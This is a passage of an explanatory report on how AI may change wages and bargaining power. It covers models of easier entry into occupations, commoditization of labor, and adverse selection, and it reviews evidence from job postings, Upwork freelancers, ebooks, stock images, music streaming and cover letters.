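wage change ≈ [(*σ* − 1) × productivity gain − growth from newcomers] ÷ (*σ* + *ε*)

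Here *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of demand, or how strongly buyers respond to price. At a value of 2, a 1 percent price cut raises sales of the occupation's output by about 2 percent. *ε* (epsilon) is the elasticity of labor supply, or how strongly the number of workers responds to pay. The growth from newcomers equals the supply shift times the share of newly qualified people who enter, divided by the occupation's existing share of the workforce.

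The productivity gain raises wages more when demand is more elastic, because clients then buy much more of the cheaper work. If *σ* were 1, it would not raise wages. A higher *ε* makes wages rise or fall less, since some workers leave when pay falls and others enter when it rises.

The formula becomes less accurate for large changes, so the following example uses the model's demand curve directly:

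new wage ÷ old wage = (new productivity ÷ old productivity)^(1 − 1/*σ*) × (new workforce ÷ old workforce)^(−1/*σ*)

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000, AI makes them 20 percent more productive, and *σ* is 2. If newcomers enlarge the occupation by 30 percent, the wage falls to $100,000 × √(1.2 ÷ 1.3), or about $96,100. If they enlarge it by only 10 percent, the wage rises to about $104,400. With the workforce fixed at those levels, the shorter formula gives a 5 percent fall in the first case and a 5 percent rise in the second. The table adds other cases, including the higher elasticity of 5 that Hosseini and Lichtinger use in their estimates.

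| Growth in the number of workers | Wage change if *σ* = 2 | Wage change if *σ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +9.5% | +15.7% |
| 10% | +4.4% | +13.5% |
| 30% | −3.9% | +9.8% |
| 100% | −22.5% | +0.7% |

Pay starts to fall once newcomers enlarge the occupation by more than 20 percent at the lower elasticity, but only once they more than double it at the higher one. Hosseini and Lichtinger call 5 a standard value for the elasticity, and Autor and Thompson used 4 in their illustrations. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor are usually between 1.4 and 2, although the outputs of different occupations may well be closer substitutes.

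Demand may be even less elastic in some professions. In Singh's interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (2026), the economist imagines that AI halves the time a freelance researcher needs for each piece of work, and competition halves the price. Researchers as a group then earn more if clients buy more than twice as much research, and less if they don't buy at least twice as much. Klein Teeselink says economists know little about which jobs would gain and which would lose. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model assumes that demand is elastic enough to prevent such a loss. With an elasticity of 0.5, the lawyers' pay in their model would fall by 17 percent even if no newcomer arrived.

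### Which occupations face the most pressure?

The number of newly qualified workers rises with an occupation's expertise requirement up to roughly the 90th percentile, then drops steeply. Upper-middle occupations therefore face the most pressure from newcomers. The pressure is small at the very top because few people are close enough to the required expertise for AI to make them qualified. At the bottom, pay rises slightly in the model as workers leave for better jobs and employers compete for those who remain.

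Productivity gains from AI also increase with expertise, but unlike competition, they keep increasing at the top. A highly specialized surgeon or engineer may therefore get most of the benefit of AI and little of the competition, while someone with upper-middle expertise gets a lot of both.

Hosseini and Lichtinger measure inequality between occupations by the variance of log wages, which was 0.201 before AI. Easier entry alone reduces it to 0.187, and productivity gains alone increase it to 0.253. With both, it rises to 0.230, so easier entry offsets a little under half of the increase from productivity gains. In their separate estimate of how steeply pay rises with expertise, the two effects are nearly equal, with the productivity effect slightly larger, so a lower elasticity of demand might reverse the result.

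A second version of the model accounts for the time people need to change occupations. It is easier for a nurse to become a doctor than to become a lawyer, even if medicine and law require similar amounts of expertise overall. GPT-5 Nano's estimates of retraining times between 94 groups of occupations average 1.15 years without AI and 0.89 years with it. In this version, which leaves out productivity gains, easier entry reduces inequality between occupations by about 9 percent. Half of that reduction happens in the first five years and 80 percent within nine.

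In this version, the number of lawyers, judges and related workers more than doubles in the long run, and their pay falls by roughly a sixth. Pay in the group that includes doctors and nurses falls by less than 1 percent. These figures are poor forecasts for licensed professions because the model estimates how hard an occupation is to enter partly from how few people have moved into it, so the estimate includes the effect of a license. The model then multiplies that difficulty by retraining time, so when AI shortens retraining, the effect of the license shrinks in proportion, even though no law has changed.

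### How reliable are these estimates?

The weakest part of the calculation is that a language model rated how language models would change the expertise tasks require. Leading models agreed closely on how much expertise tasks require without AI, but they may share the same mistakes. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that the ratings with AI assistance are especially hard to validate. They did compare their results with records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. People more often delegated tasks rated as automatable, and more often asked for explanations on tasks rated as becoming easier with AI. The correlations were modest, and they don't measure whether using AI makes people competent.

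The trouble that IG's technology specialists had with AI drafts suggests that some of these ratings may be too optimistic. If a worker needs most of a profession's training to check AI's answers, the true threshold may hardly move. But newer models can do more than GPT-5.2 could, and a task that AI takes over completely no longer requires a worker who can do it.

The model also keeps the set of tasks and occupations fixed. In the past, new kinds of work have created a lot of scarce expertise. Autor and Thompson report that about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But they warn that the people who benefit from new expertise are usually not the ones whose old expertise has lost its value. For example, a translator who loses work to AI gains little from a new shortage of people who can audit AI systems.

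The model also doesn't predict how quickly employers will adopt AI, or whether they will buy it instead of hiring. Replacing a trainee with an AI agent is a separate effect from making trainees more productive or exposing workers to competition from newcomers. When Hosseini and Lichtinger added replacement to the model, inequality could rise or fall considerably, depending on assumptions for which they had little evidence.

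For bargaining power, the most important simplification may be that competition sets every wage. In the model, no employer has the power to set wages and keep much of the productivity gain for itself. Everyone above the threshold also does the job equally well, so a lawyer with an exceptional trial record would earn the same as a newcomer who barely qualifies. The estimates therefore describe an occupation's average scarcity premium and may be badly wrong for its best-known members.

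### Tests with job advertisements

Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey conducted the closest test of the theory with data from the ChatGPT period, analyzing hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), postings fell by an average of 6.1 percent in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI. Wages rose where AI could do the less skilled parts of a job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where it could do the specialized parts, as with junior software engineers.

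Other accounts of the same research are more cautious about the fall in pay. Hosseini and Lichtinger say it found that advertised wages rise when automation raises the expertise a job requires, but not when automation lowers it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the increase as slight over two and a half years. Klein Teeselink himself told Singh that this was "early evidence" from a comparison between jobs with the same number of exposed tasks. On that description, jobs that stand to lose their easy tasks have done better on pay than jobs that stand to lose their hard ones, as Autor and Thompson's framework predicts, but pay need not have fallen in either group.

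Job postings are also a limited test because they show the pay offered to new recruits, not what existing staff earn or how many newly qualified people applied. ChatGPT's release is an imperfect dividing line. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that British job advertisements in exposed occupations were already changing before the release. Most exposed jobs in Britain can be done from home, so the effects of AI are hard to separate from those of remote work. Klein Teeselink and Carey's comparison of equally exposed jobs should avoid some of this problem, but it would still mislead if pay was already rising faster in the jobs whose easy tasks were exposed.

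There is some evidence of people entering work that used to be beyond them. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of Brazilian software records by de Souza, which found that AI used in production increased the employment of young and low-skilled workers by letting them do complex tasks. Evidence from Germany, however, suggests that AI has mostly helped people who were already experts. *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) linked German workers' earnings from 2017 to 2023 to the share of local vacancies in their occupation that asked for AI skills. When that share doubled, earnings rose by 0.65 percent, or about €403 a year, for workers in the most complex jobs and fell by up to 0.3 percent for other workers. The paper concludes that AI may deepen inequality.

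Nearly all of that period came before generative AI was in common use. Specialists often built or operated the AI of those years, and it gave outsiders little of the specialists' knowledge. It may therefore have made experts more productive without creating many new competitors for them.

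## How does AI make skilled workers interchangeable?

Besides facing competition from newcomers, a contract lawyer may become easier for her employer to replace. If an average lawyer with AI drafts almost as well as an excellent one, the firm loses little when the excellent lawyer leaves, so it has less reason to pay her to stay. This is called the commoditization of labor, in which workers become interchangeable because output depends less on who does the work.

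Adam Smith emphasized how much more people produce when their tasks are simple. Karl Marx wrote in 1849 that when anyone can do a worker's job, "competitors crowd upon him on all sides". *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) combines both effects in one mathematical model.

### When know-how matters less

In the model, a job consists of many tasks, and a person performs all of them. For some tasks the firm has a standard method that gives the same result whoever follows it, as an espresso machine does in a café. For the rest, the result depends on the worker's know-how. The output of the job is

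output = *z*^*s* × *ω*^(1 − *s*)

where *z* is the quality of the firm's technology, *ω* (omega) is the worker's know-how, and *s* is the share of tasks that the firm has standardized. If *s* is 0, only the worker matters. If *s* is 1, only the technology does.

Suppose one worker has twice the know-how of another. Both use the same technology, so *z* cancels, and the first produces 2^(1 − *s*) times as much as the second.

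| Share of tasks standardized (*s*) | Extra output from the better worker | Output lost if the weaker worker replaces her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 13% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

At 0.2, the firm would pay a lot to keep her, but at 0.8 it can let her go and lose about an eighth of the output.

The firm also becomes less choosy about applicants. In the model, an employer learns how well someone suits a job only when they meet, and it rejects anyone below a minimum standard. As *s* rises, firms with good technology lower that standard and fill their vacancies faster. Something similar happened in retail warehouses, where workers once had to remember where products were and now follow directions from a device. According to research quoted by Fukui and colleagues, training them now takes two or three days, down from two or three weeks.

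### Why pay falls while the jobs remain

Automation can lower pay by removing work, whereas commoditization lowers it even though the firm still needs a person in every job, because it improves the firm's outside option. If one worker turns down the firm's offer, another will do nearly as well.

Fukui and colleagues adapt the textbook formula for an employer with wage-setting power. Their version first subtracts what the position would be worth to the firm if it were vacant:

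wage = (output per worker − annual value of a vacancy) × *ε* ÷ (1 + *ε*)

Here *ε* describes how strongly the supply of workers to a single firm responds to its pay. A vacancy has value because the firm can fill it later. Suppose, with invented figures, that *ε* is 4 and a worker produces $200,000 a year. If a vacancy were worth nothing, she would earn $160,000. If standardization makes the position so easy to fill that a vacancy is worth $50,000 a year, she earns $120,000 for the same output. (In the full model, *ε* and output change too.)

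This only works if the job outlasts the person who holds it and new positions are expensive to create. A restaurant chain that has built a kitchen still has the kitchen when the cook quits. Many economic models assume that a job disappears with the worker, or that firms keep creating positions until a vacancy is worth nothing. When Fukui and colleagues made vacancies short-lived in their model, their main results reversed, and standardization lowered output per worker and raised the share of output that went to wages.

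The labor market also has to be imperfectly competitive. If the cook could immediately move to any other kitchen at the going rate, an employer who paid less than her work was worth would lose her. In the model, finding a job takes time, so people accept wages below the value of what they produce.

Workers do benefit when employers become less choosy, because jobs are easier to find. At firms with very good technology, a job seeker's expected gain from meeting the employer rises despite the lower wage, because the firm is more likely to hire them.

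Whether workers as a whole receive a smaller share of output depends on how unequal firms are. If all firms were the same and all standardized their work, labor's share would not change. McDonald's could easily replace a cook, but the cook could just as easily get a job at Burger King. But some firms have better technology, and they gain the most from standardizing. These firms pay out a smaller share of their output as wages. Because they fill vacancies quickly, they end up employing more of the workforce, which lowers labor's share across the economy.

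Fukui and colleagues then asked how far the model could explain the American economy between 1980 and 2023. They chose a cost of standardization that reproduces the growth of companies with at least 10,000 employees, whose share of employment rose by 4.3 percentage points. In the simulation, these companies raise *s* from 0.5 to about 0.63. Their output per worker rises by more than 25 percent, while their wages fall by about 8 percent. The premium they pay over the smallest firms falls from more than 50 percent to about 30 percent. The actual premium fell from almost 60 percent in the 1980s to about 20 percent in the 2010s. Theories in which big companies grow only by becoming more productive predict a rising premium, because they would have to raise pay to attract more staff.

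The good fit doesn't establish that standardization was the cause. *Discussion of “The Commoditization of Labor”* (Kim, 2026) points out that the original paper doesn't measure standardization directly. Better working conditions at large firms, or better ways of monitoring staff, might also have reduced the premium. The model also leaves out the possibility that people in standardized jobs quit more often, which would offset some of what their employers save on pay.

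### From warehouses to AI

Fukui and colleagues wrote about shops, warehouses and call centers, so applying their model to AI extends their work. The first part of the argument carries over fairly well. In the Argentine experiment, an AI assistant closed most of the gap between more and less educated people, as a higher *s* would.

The rest of the model is harder to apply to professional work. All workers in the model start out equal and differ only in how well they suit a particular job, so nobody has ten years of training that AI could devalue. Professional jobs also vary in how well they survive the departure of the person doing them. A company still has the position and the work when its in-house lawyer leaves, but a law firm partner may take her clients with her, leaving little for a replacement to do.

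AI may also make employers more alike. If every law firm can rent the same model, law firms are more like McDonald's and Burger King, where labor's share holds up. Labor's share would be more likely to fall if a few firms combined AI with data, clients or procedures that competitors couldn't copy.

### When adequate work becomes easy

AI could also lower pay in jobs where careful people still do much better work than careless ones. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) examine jobs where the employer cannot observe effort and can only reward results. They assume that AI makes adequate work much easier but very careful work only somewhat easier.

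In an example with invented figures, a researcher writes market reports for a consulting firm. A sound report is worth $1,000 to the firm and an unsound one nothing. Careful work always produces a sound report, while minimal effort does so 60 percent of the time. The researcher could earn $50 elsewhere, after allowing for effort. The firm can either pay only for sound reports, to encourage care, or pay a flat fee and accept minimal effort.

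If the firm pays only for sound reports, a researcher who skimps still gets paid 60 percent of the time. Being careful therefore raises her expected income by only 40 percent of the payment, and that has to cover the extra effort:

payment for careful work = (cost of careful work − cost of minimal work) ÷ (1 − chance that minimal work succeeds)

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of careful work to the researcher | $300 | $260 |
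| Cost of minimal work to the researcher | $140 | $40 |
| Payment needed for careful work | $400 | $550 |
| Firm's profit from careful work | $600 | $450 |
| Flat fee for minimal work | $190 | $90 |
| Firm's expected profit from minimal work | $410 | $510 |

AI changes the firm's most profitable choice from paying for careful work to paying the flat fee. Fahn and colleagues would say that a bad job has replaced a good one. They see this as a modern form of deskilling, in the sense that the job demands less judgment and responsibility. The researcher's gain from the job, after accounting for her effort, falls from $100 to $50, and the firm's profit falls from $600 to $510.

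The firm and the researcher would both be better off if AI had never arrived, but the firm may be unable to keep it out because researchers can use a chatbot without telling anyone. If the firm kept paying $400 per sound report, a researcher with AI would expect to clear $200 by skimping and only $140 by being careful.

A better outside option can preserve the good job. If the researcher could earn $150 elsewhere, the flat fee would have to be $190, and the firm would make more by paying $550 for careful work. In a version of the model with a whole labor market, the loss of good jobs can reinforce itself. As good jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer of them, which weakens every worker's outside option and makes bad jobs even more attractive to employers. Fahn and colleagues suggest that unemployment benefits and unions could help prevent this.

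They did not test the theory with data, and it depends heavily on their assumption about effort. The early experiments, in which AI helped weaker writers and newer support agents most, measured output and speed, so they support the theory only indirectly. If AI saved as much effort on careful work as on minimal work, the payment in the example would stay at $400. An AI system that caught unsound reports would lower the payment, because skimping would succeed less often. The theory seems most plausible for work whose faults stay hidden for a long time.

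### Automating the jobs that pay best

Bargaining power can itself make a worker a target for replacement. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studies what economists call rents, the part of a wage above what a worker could earn elsewhere. Unions, licensing rules and individual bargaining can all create these rents.

Suppose a union agreement pays a worker $40 an hour when her next-best job pays $30, and a machine can do the same work for $35. The employer saves $5 an hour by installing the machine, which it would not have bought at a wage of $30. But the economy as a whole loses, because it spends $35 on machinery to free a worker whose time is worth $30 elsewhere.

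Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation in the United States from 1980 to 2016 pushed people out of jobs that paid about 35 percent more than they could earn elsewhere. Within the groups of workers most exposed to automation, wages fell furthest between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where these better-paid jobs were. Losing that extra pay accounts for about a fifth of these groups' decline in relative pay. By the same estimates, automating the wrong jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation.

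These results predate generative AI and mostly concern people without college degrees. The definition of rents excludes high pay for specialized skill, so a surgeon's pay would count as a rent only to the extent that it comes from restrictions on who may operate. The theory implies that a license gives employers an extra reason to automate the work it covers, though the law may stop them.

The model also assumes that rents do not adjust when a cheaper machine appears. A worker protected by a national union contract may be unable to offer to work for less, whereas a freelancer can cut her rate immediately.

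### A test on Upwork

Freelance platforms are a good place to study commoditization because clients there choose among many similar people and can see their qualifications and rates. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, used data from Upwork, a large online marketplace for short-term contracts. From the roughly 202,000 profiles searchable in March 2026, they kept the 49,610 freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a field of work. Those freelancers completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

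Siddiq and Zhang sorted the information about each freelancer into four groups:

- Self-presentation, such as the profile's title, description and list of skills
- Credentials, such as education, past employers and a portfolio
- Reputation, such as ratings and comments from earlier clients
- Price, meaning the posted hourly rate

They call the first three human capital signals. For each quarter, they used all four groups to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get. They then repeated the prediction with all 16 combinations of the groups to see how much each group raised or lowered the result.

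Finally, they used difference-in-differences to compare more and less exposed fields before and after the release of ChatGPT. Translation had the highest exposure score, 0.8, compared with 0.20 for accounting and 0.02 for photography. These are the changes in the most exposed field relative to a field with no exposure:

| | Whole period after ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
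| Weight of human capital signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Weight of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

The weight given to self-presentation, credentials and reputation fell by between 2.4 and 2.9 percent each. AI now lets anyone write a polished profile or cover letter, which could explain the drop for self-presentation but is a poor explanation for the drop for ratings from past clients.

The 7.8 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The weights of the four groups add up to predicted demand, so when demand fell by 7 percent, their total had to fall by about as much, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. A profile's text also reveals its owner's occupation. If clients needed fewer translators but judged each one as before, the word "translator" in a profile would predict fewer contracts, and the method could record that as a loss of weight for human capital. The increase in the weight of price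 is stronger evidence because it went against the overall decline.

Price could have come to matter more because clients had begun to treat a high rate as a sign of quality, so Siddiq and Zhang checked who was getting the work. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with stronger signals got more contracts, and expensive freelancers got more than cheap ones. In the most exposed field, the stronger half's lead narrowed by an extra 6.2 percent after ChatGPT, and by 10.3 percent in the final year. The more expensive half's lead narrowed by 3.2 percent, which could be due to chance, and by 7.9 percent in the final year. Demand therefore moved toward cheaper freelancers, as it would if clients saw them as closer substitutes for expensive ones.

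These tests are less conclusive than the percentages make them appear, because exposure differs by field and there are only 102 fields. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the fields 2,000 times and repeated the analysis. About 35 percent of the shuffles produced a change at least as large as the 6.2 percent narrowing. For the final year, the figures were about 17 percent for human capital and 12 percent for price. Few shuffles matched both changes at once (0.5 percent for the final year), so the combined pattern is much stronger evidence than either result alone.

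The data have other weaknesses:

- Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only once, in March 2026, and had to assume that descriptions, credentials and rates had been similar earlier. Rates at least seem fairly stable. An individual's hourly pay typically varied by about $8 over the period, compared with $46 between freelancers.
- People who had closed their accounts are missing. If the most expensive translators gave up and left, the study can't show it.
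- The mix of clients or jobs may have changed. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* notes that the researchers cannot fully separate this from a change in how clients judge freelancers. If clients with simple texts kept hiring and clients with difficult ones stopped, cheap translators would gain even if nobody had changed their mind about expertise.
- The exposure scores seem out of date. Graphic design scores 0 and software development 0.053, although image generators and coding agents can now do much of that work. The comparison group therefore includes many people whom AI has affected.

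The study also measures who gets hired, not whether individual freelancers now earn less per hour, and most Upwork contracts are short, so clients rarely have a long-term position to fill. Siddiq and Zhang's results therefore support the first part of Fukui and colleagues' theory, that buyers care less about who does the work, but do not test its explanation for falling wages.

### Who lost work on the platforms, and who gained?

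The best-known early study, *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024), followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs that writers, editors and proofreaders got each month fell by 2 percent and their earnings fell by 5.2 percent, relative to freelancers in less affected occupations. The release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had almost the same effect on designers and artists. Earnings fell by more than the number of jobs, which suggests that the remaining jobs were smaller or paid less.

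Hui and colleagues found signs that the best freelancers lost the most, using several measures of quality, including past earnings, past performance and hourly rate. In *Is generative AI a job killer?*, published by Brookings, they suggest that less experienced people using AI could come close to top-quality work, so clients saw less value in paying extra. Their data have the same weakness as Siddiq and Zhang's, because they come from a single look at the profiles that remained open. They also end only five months after ChatGPT appeared.

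Demirci and colleagues counted job advertisements and found much larger declines. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes their finding that posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 percent relative to work that AI could not easily do, and that posts for image work fell by 17 percent. Some freelancers left the platform, but competition among those who stayed still increased. The departures may help explain why Hui and colleagues found a smaller decline, since fewer people were competing for the remaining jobs.

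*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers, reports that Jing Liu and colleagues also found fewer jobs, clients and new freelancers in writing and coding after ChatGPT. AI does not seem to have drawn more newcomers into those fields on this platform, perhaps because clients could use ChatGPT to do the work themselves, which left little for freelancers.

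Some freelancers gained. Teutloff and colleagues, whose study is also summarized in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, separated work that AI could replace from work that it complements, such as machine learning programming. Demand for writing and translation fell, most sharply for short jobs. In the complementary fields, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds a similar division across the platform research, with losses in language work and gains in technical work.

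Experience became more valuable in those fields, which is the reverse of commoditization. This fits the experiments in which workers with more expertise got better results from AI. Clients who need a product description can judge the result and may not care who wrote it, but those who need a machine learning system still have to find someone who knows what to build. Coding is among both the losers and the winners, probably because it ranges from small scripts to whole systems. These studies are weak evidence of programmers' position in 2026, since coding agents have improved so much.

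Even freelancers who keep their clients may not keep the gains from working faster. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most used generative AI, and most of those who did expected it to shrink their market, though they generally thought it would replace other people. Their accounts suggest that once clients use the same tools, the clients know how little time a job takes and set the price accordingly.

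## What happens when cheap AI output floods a market?

Freelancers on Upwork usually find a client before they start work, but novelists, photographers and musicians often do the work first and then compete for buyers with everything else on sale. When AI makes novels and songs cheaper to produce, many more appear, but readers and listeners have no more free time. The average work gets less attention, and buyers have to sort through more to find something good. If they can't recognize good work before they pay, they may stop paying extra for it, and the people who produce it may give up.

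This need not happen in every market. Buyers may simply ignore the new material, or they may like it better than the old.

### When buyers cannot recognize good work

Economists call the last part of this process adverse selection. In George Akerlof's 1970 example, owners of used cars know whether their cars are bad, but buyers don't. Buyers offer a price that reflects the average car, so people with good cars decide not to sell.

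Suppose that companies buy instruction manuals from freelance technical writers. (The figures are invented.) A good manual is worth $500 to a company and a bad one $100. A careful writer won't take the job for less than $300, because she can earn that elsewhere. The company only learns which kind it bought when customers start to complain, so it will pay no more than the average value:

price = share of good manuals × $500 + share of bad manuals × $100

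| Share of manuals that are good | Most a company will pay | What careful writers do |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $420 | Stay |
| 60% | $340 | Stay, but earn $80 less |
| 40% | $260 | Leave |

AI lets anyone produce a manual that looks professional. Few people could do so before, and most manuals on sale were good. Once fewer than half are good, the price falls below $300 and the careful writers leave. Only bad manuals remain, and the price drops to $100. A company would still gladly pay $400 for a good manual, and a careful writer would accept, but she can't show that hers is good.

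The company could have an expert check manuals before it buys. If each check costs $60 and 40 percent of manuals are good, finding a good one takes 2.5 checks on average and costs $150. That leaves at most $350 for the writer, so she stays. If fewer than 30 percent are good, checking costs more than $200 per good manual and the company can pay her less than $300, so she leaves. A flood of bad work can therefore hurt good producers even when buyers can detect it.

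### Books

Amazon's ebook store has had one of the largest floods. Monthly releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied a representative sample of more than 333,000 ebooks released since 2020. They used popularity as their measure of quality, counting how many people had rated each book and adjusting for its age.

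Average quality fell, but readers can still gain from a flood of mostly worse books if they can avoid the bad ones. For example, if monthly releases rise from 1,000 to 3,000 while the share of good books falls from 10 to 5 percent, the number of good books rises from 100 to 150. Similarly, Reimers and Waldfogel found that the 100 most popular releases in each category and month were about as good as before, and the next thousand were better.

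Reimers and Waldfogel first estimated that language models could eventually raise the benefit readers get from the book market by a quarter to a half. In a revised version, which uses AI detection, they put the gain from AI books in 2025 at 7 percent. By then, more than half of new releases contained AI text. These estimates come from a standard demand model, which treats every book as one the reader could choose and leaves out the time people spend searching.

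In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) predict from theory that cheap AI content will shrink the middle of the quality range. This has not happened to ebooks so far, since the number of moderately popular ones has increased.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures what authors earn, which Reimers and Waldfogel did not. It covers 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran the full text of each novel through an AI detector and matched it to daily sales on Amazon. Novels with more than 25 percent AI text made up 20 percent of the sample but earned only 11 percent of revenue around their launch. Their share of all sales, however, grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

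Between 2023 and 2025, the average novel without AI text earned less in seven of eight genres, counting revenue from advance orders to 90 days after publication. Revenue rose by 35 percent in the eighth, fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI arrived last and was least common. Because this comparison covers the same period after each book's release, it is more informative than the paper's most striking figures, which show that the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Those figures start with the few sampled novels that had come out by March 2023 and leave out older books, so most of that growth would have happened without AI.

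Human authors seem to earn less per book in the genres where AI has spread most, though Chakrabarty and colleagues stress that these are associations. Genres differ in many ways besides AI use, and the group of books without AI text also changes over time. If successful novelists start using AI, their books leave that group and its average earnings fall, even if none of the remaining authors earn less.

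Some authors who use AI have done very well. Readers spent $1.7 million, before Amazon's commission, on eight books published under one name. Of the 385 authors who released more books containing AI text after their first, 287 increased their monthly output. None of the books in the study disclosed whether they contained AI text, so readers had little chance to avoid it.

### Stock images

One large stock-image marketplace requires sellers to label AI images. Its buyers are businesses and journalists who need, say, a picture of a woman filling up her car. In December 2022, the marketplace began accepting AI images for some subjects but excluded them from others, mainly because of legal concerns about brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) used the excluded subjects as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences study.

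| | Change after AI images arrived |
|---|---|
| Active sellers per month | +88% |
| Sellers of non-AI images | about −23% |
| New images per month | +78% |
| Total sales | +39% |

Human producers clearly lost here. About 230 left each month, and sales of non-AI images fell substantially. Buyers probably gained, because they bought more images and had 28 to 35 percent more variety to choose from. The quality of new images, measured by a statistical model's sales predictions, rose by about 2 percent.

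Buyers could see which images came from AI and bought them anyway, and the marketplace reviewed every submission, so adverse selection is a poor explanation for these losses. All images sold at the same fixed price, so sellers lost income through fewer sales rather than lower rates. Each image, AI or not, became less likely to sell.

Human-made images of people held up better than those of other subjects, possibly because a seller needs a signed release from the person shown, which is harder to provide for an invented face. In small niche markets, production went almost entirely to AI. An obscure specialty may not protect an illustrator, because few images of such subjects existed before and a cheap new one has little competition.

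### Music

In music, AI accounts for a large share of new tracks but a very small share of listening. The French streaming service Deezer received 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025. The later figures below come from Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and a company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

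| | AI tracks per day | Share of new tracks | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later in 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Similarly, Apple Music reports that fully AI-generated music makes up more than a third of its monthly uploads but less than 0.5 percent of listening (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*).

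Deezer says that up to 85 percent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 percent across its whole catalogue. Fraudulent streams are those generated by bots or similar methods to collect royalties. If fraud is still at that level, real listening to AI tracks makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams. Deezer licenses its detection software to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing the problem.

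Fraud can cost musicians money even if nobody likes the tracks, because royalties come out of a limited pool, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Deezer withholds royalties for streams it identifies as fraudulent. Even if every AI stream earned full royalties, a 3 percent share of streams would take only about 3 percent of a fixed pool. CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, has forecast that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028. The streaming figures don't yet show losses near that scale, but they leave out music that people used to commission for advertisements and videos.

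In a blind test with two AI songs and one human one, 97 percent of people could not tell them apart, so worse sound does not explain why listeners would avoid AI music. In a later poll, 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Yet of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one such track.

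Deezer's policies probably explain part of the small share. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reports that the service keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, and that in July 2026 it announced it would delete tracks linked to fraud or left unplayed for months. Human musicians may be largely unaffected so far because streaming services do much of the sorting for listeners, and that protection depends on the services continuing to do so.

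### Cover letters that anyone can write

Job applicants also flood employers with AI-written cover letters. A well-tailored letter used to help employers identify strong candidates, because it took time to write and strong candidates found it easier. Economists call this a costly signal, but AI now lets any applicant write a well-tailored letter with little effort.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for programming jobs on Freelancer.com, using a language model to score how closely each cover letter fitted the job. Before such models were common, a letter scoring one standard deviation above average improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Once the models were common, employers put much less weight on tailored letters, and a high-scoring letter no longer predicted that the applicant would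 complete the job.

To estimate what this does to hiring, they built a model of the market as it was before AI and removed the letters from it. Employers then had to choose on price and on what the profile showed. These were the results:

- The most able fifth of workers got 19 percent fewer jobs, and the least able fifth got 14 percent more.
- Average wages fell by 5 percent.
- Workers as a group were 4 percent worse off, after allowing for the time they saved on letters.
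- Employers gained by less than 1 percent, because lower pay roughly made up for weaker hires.

Able programmers lose in the model because they tend to have higher costs, like the careful writer with her $300 minimum. They can't compete on price, and without the letter they can't prove they are worth more. The model simulates a market where letters carry no information at all, so the actual effect may be smaller.

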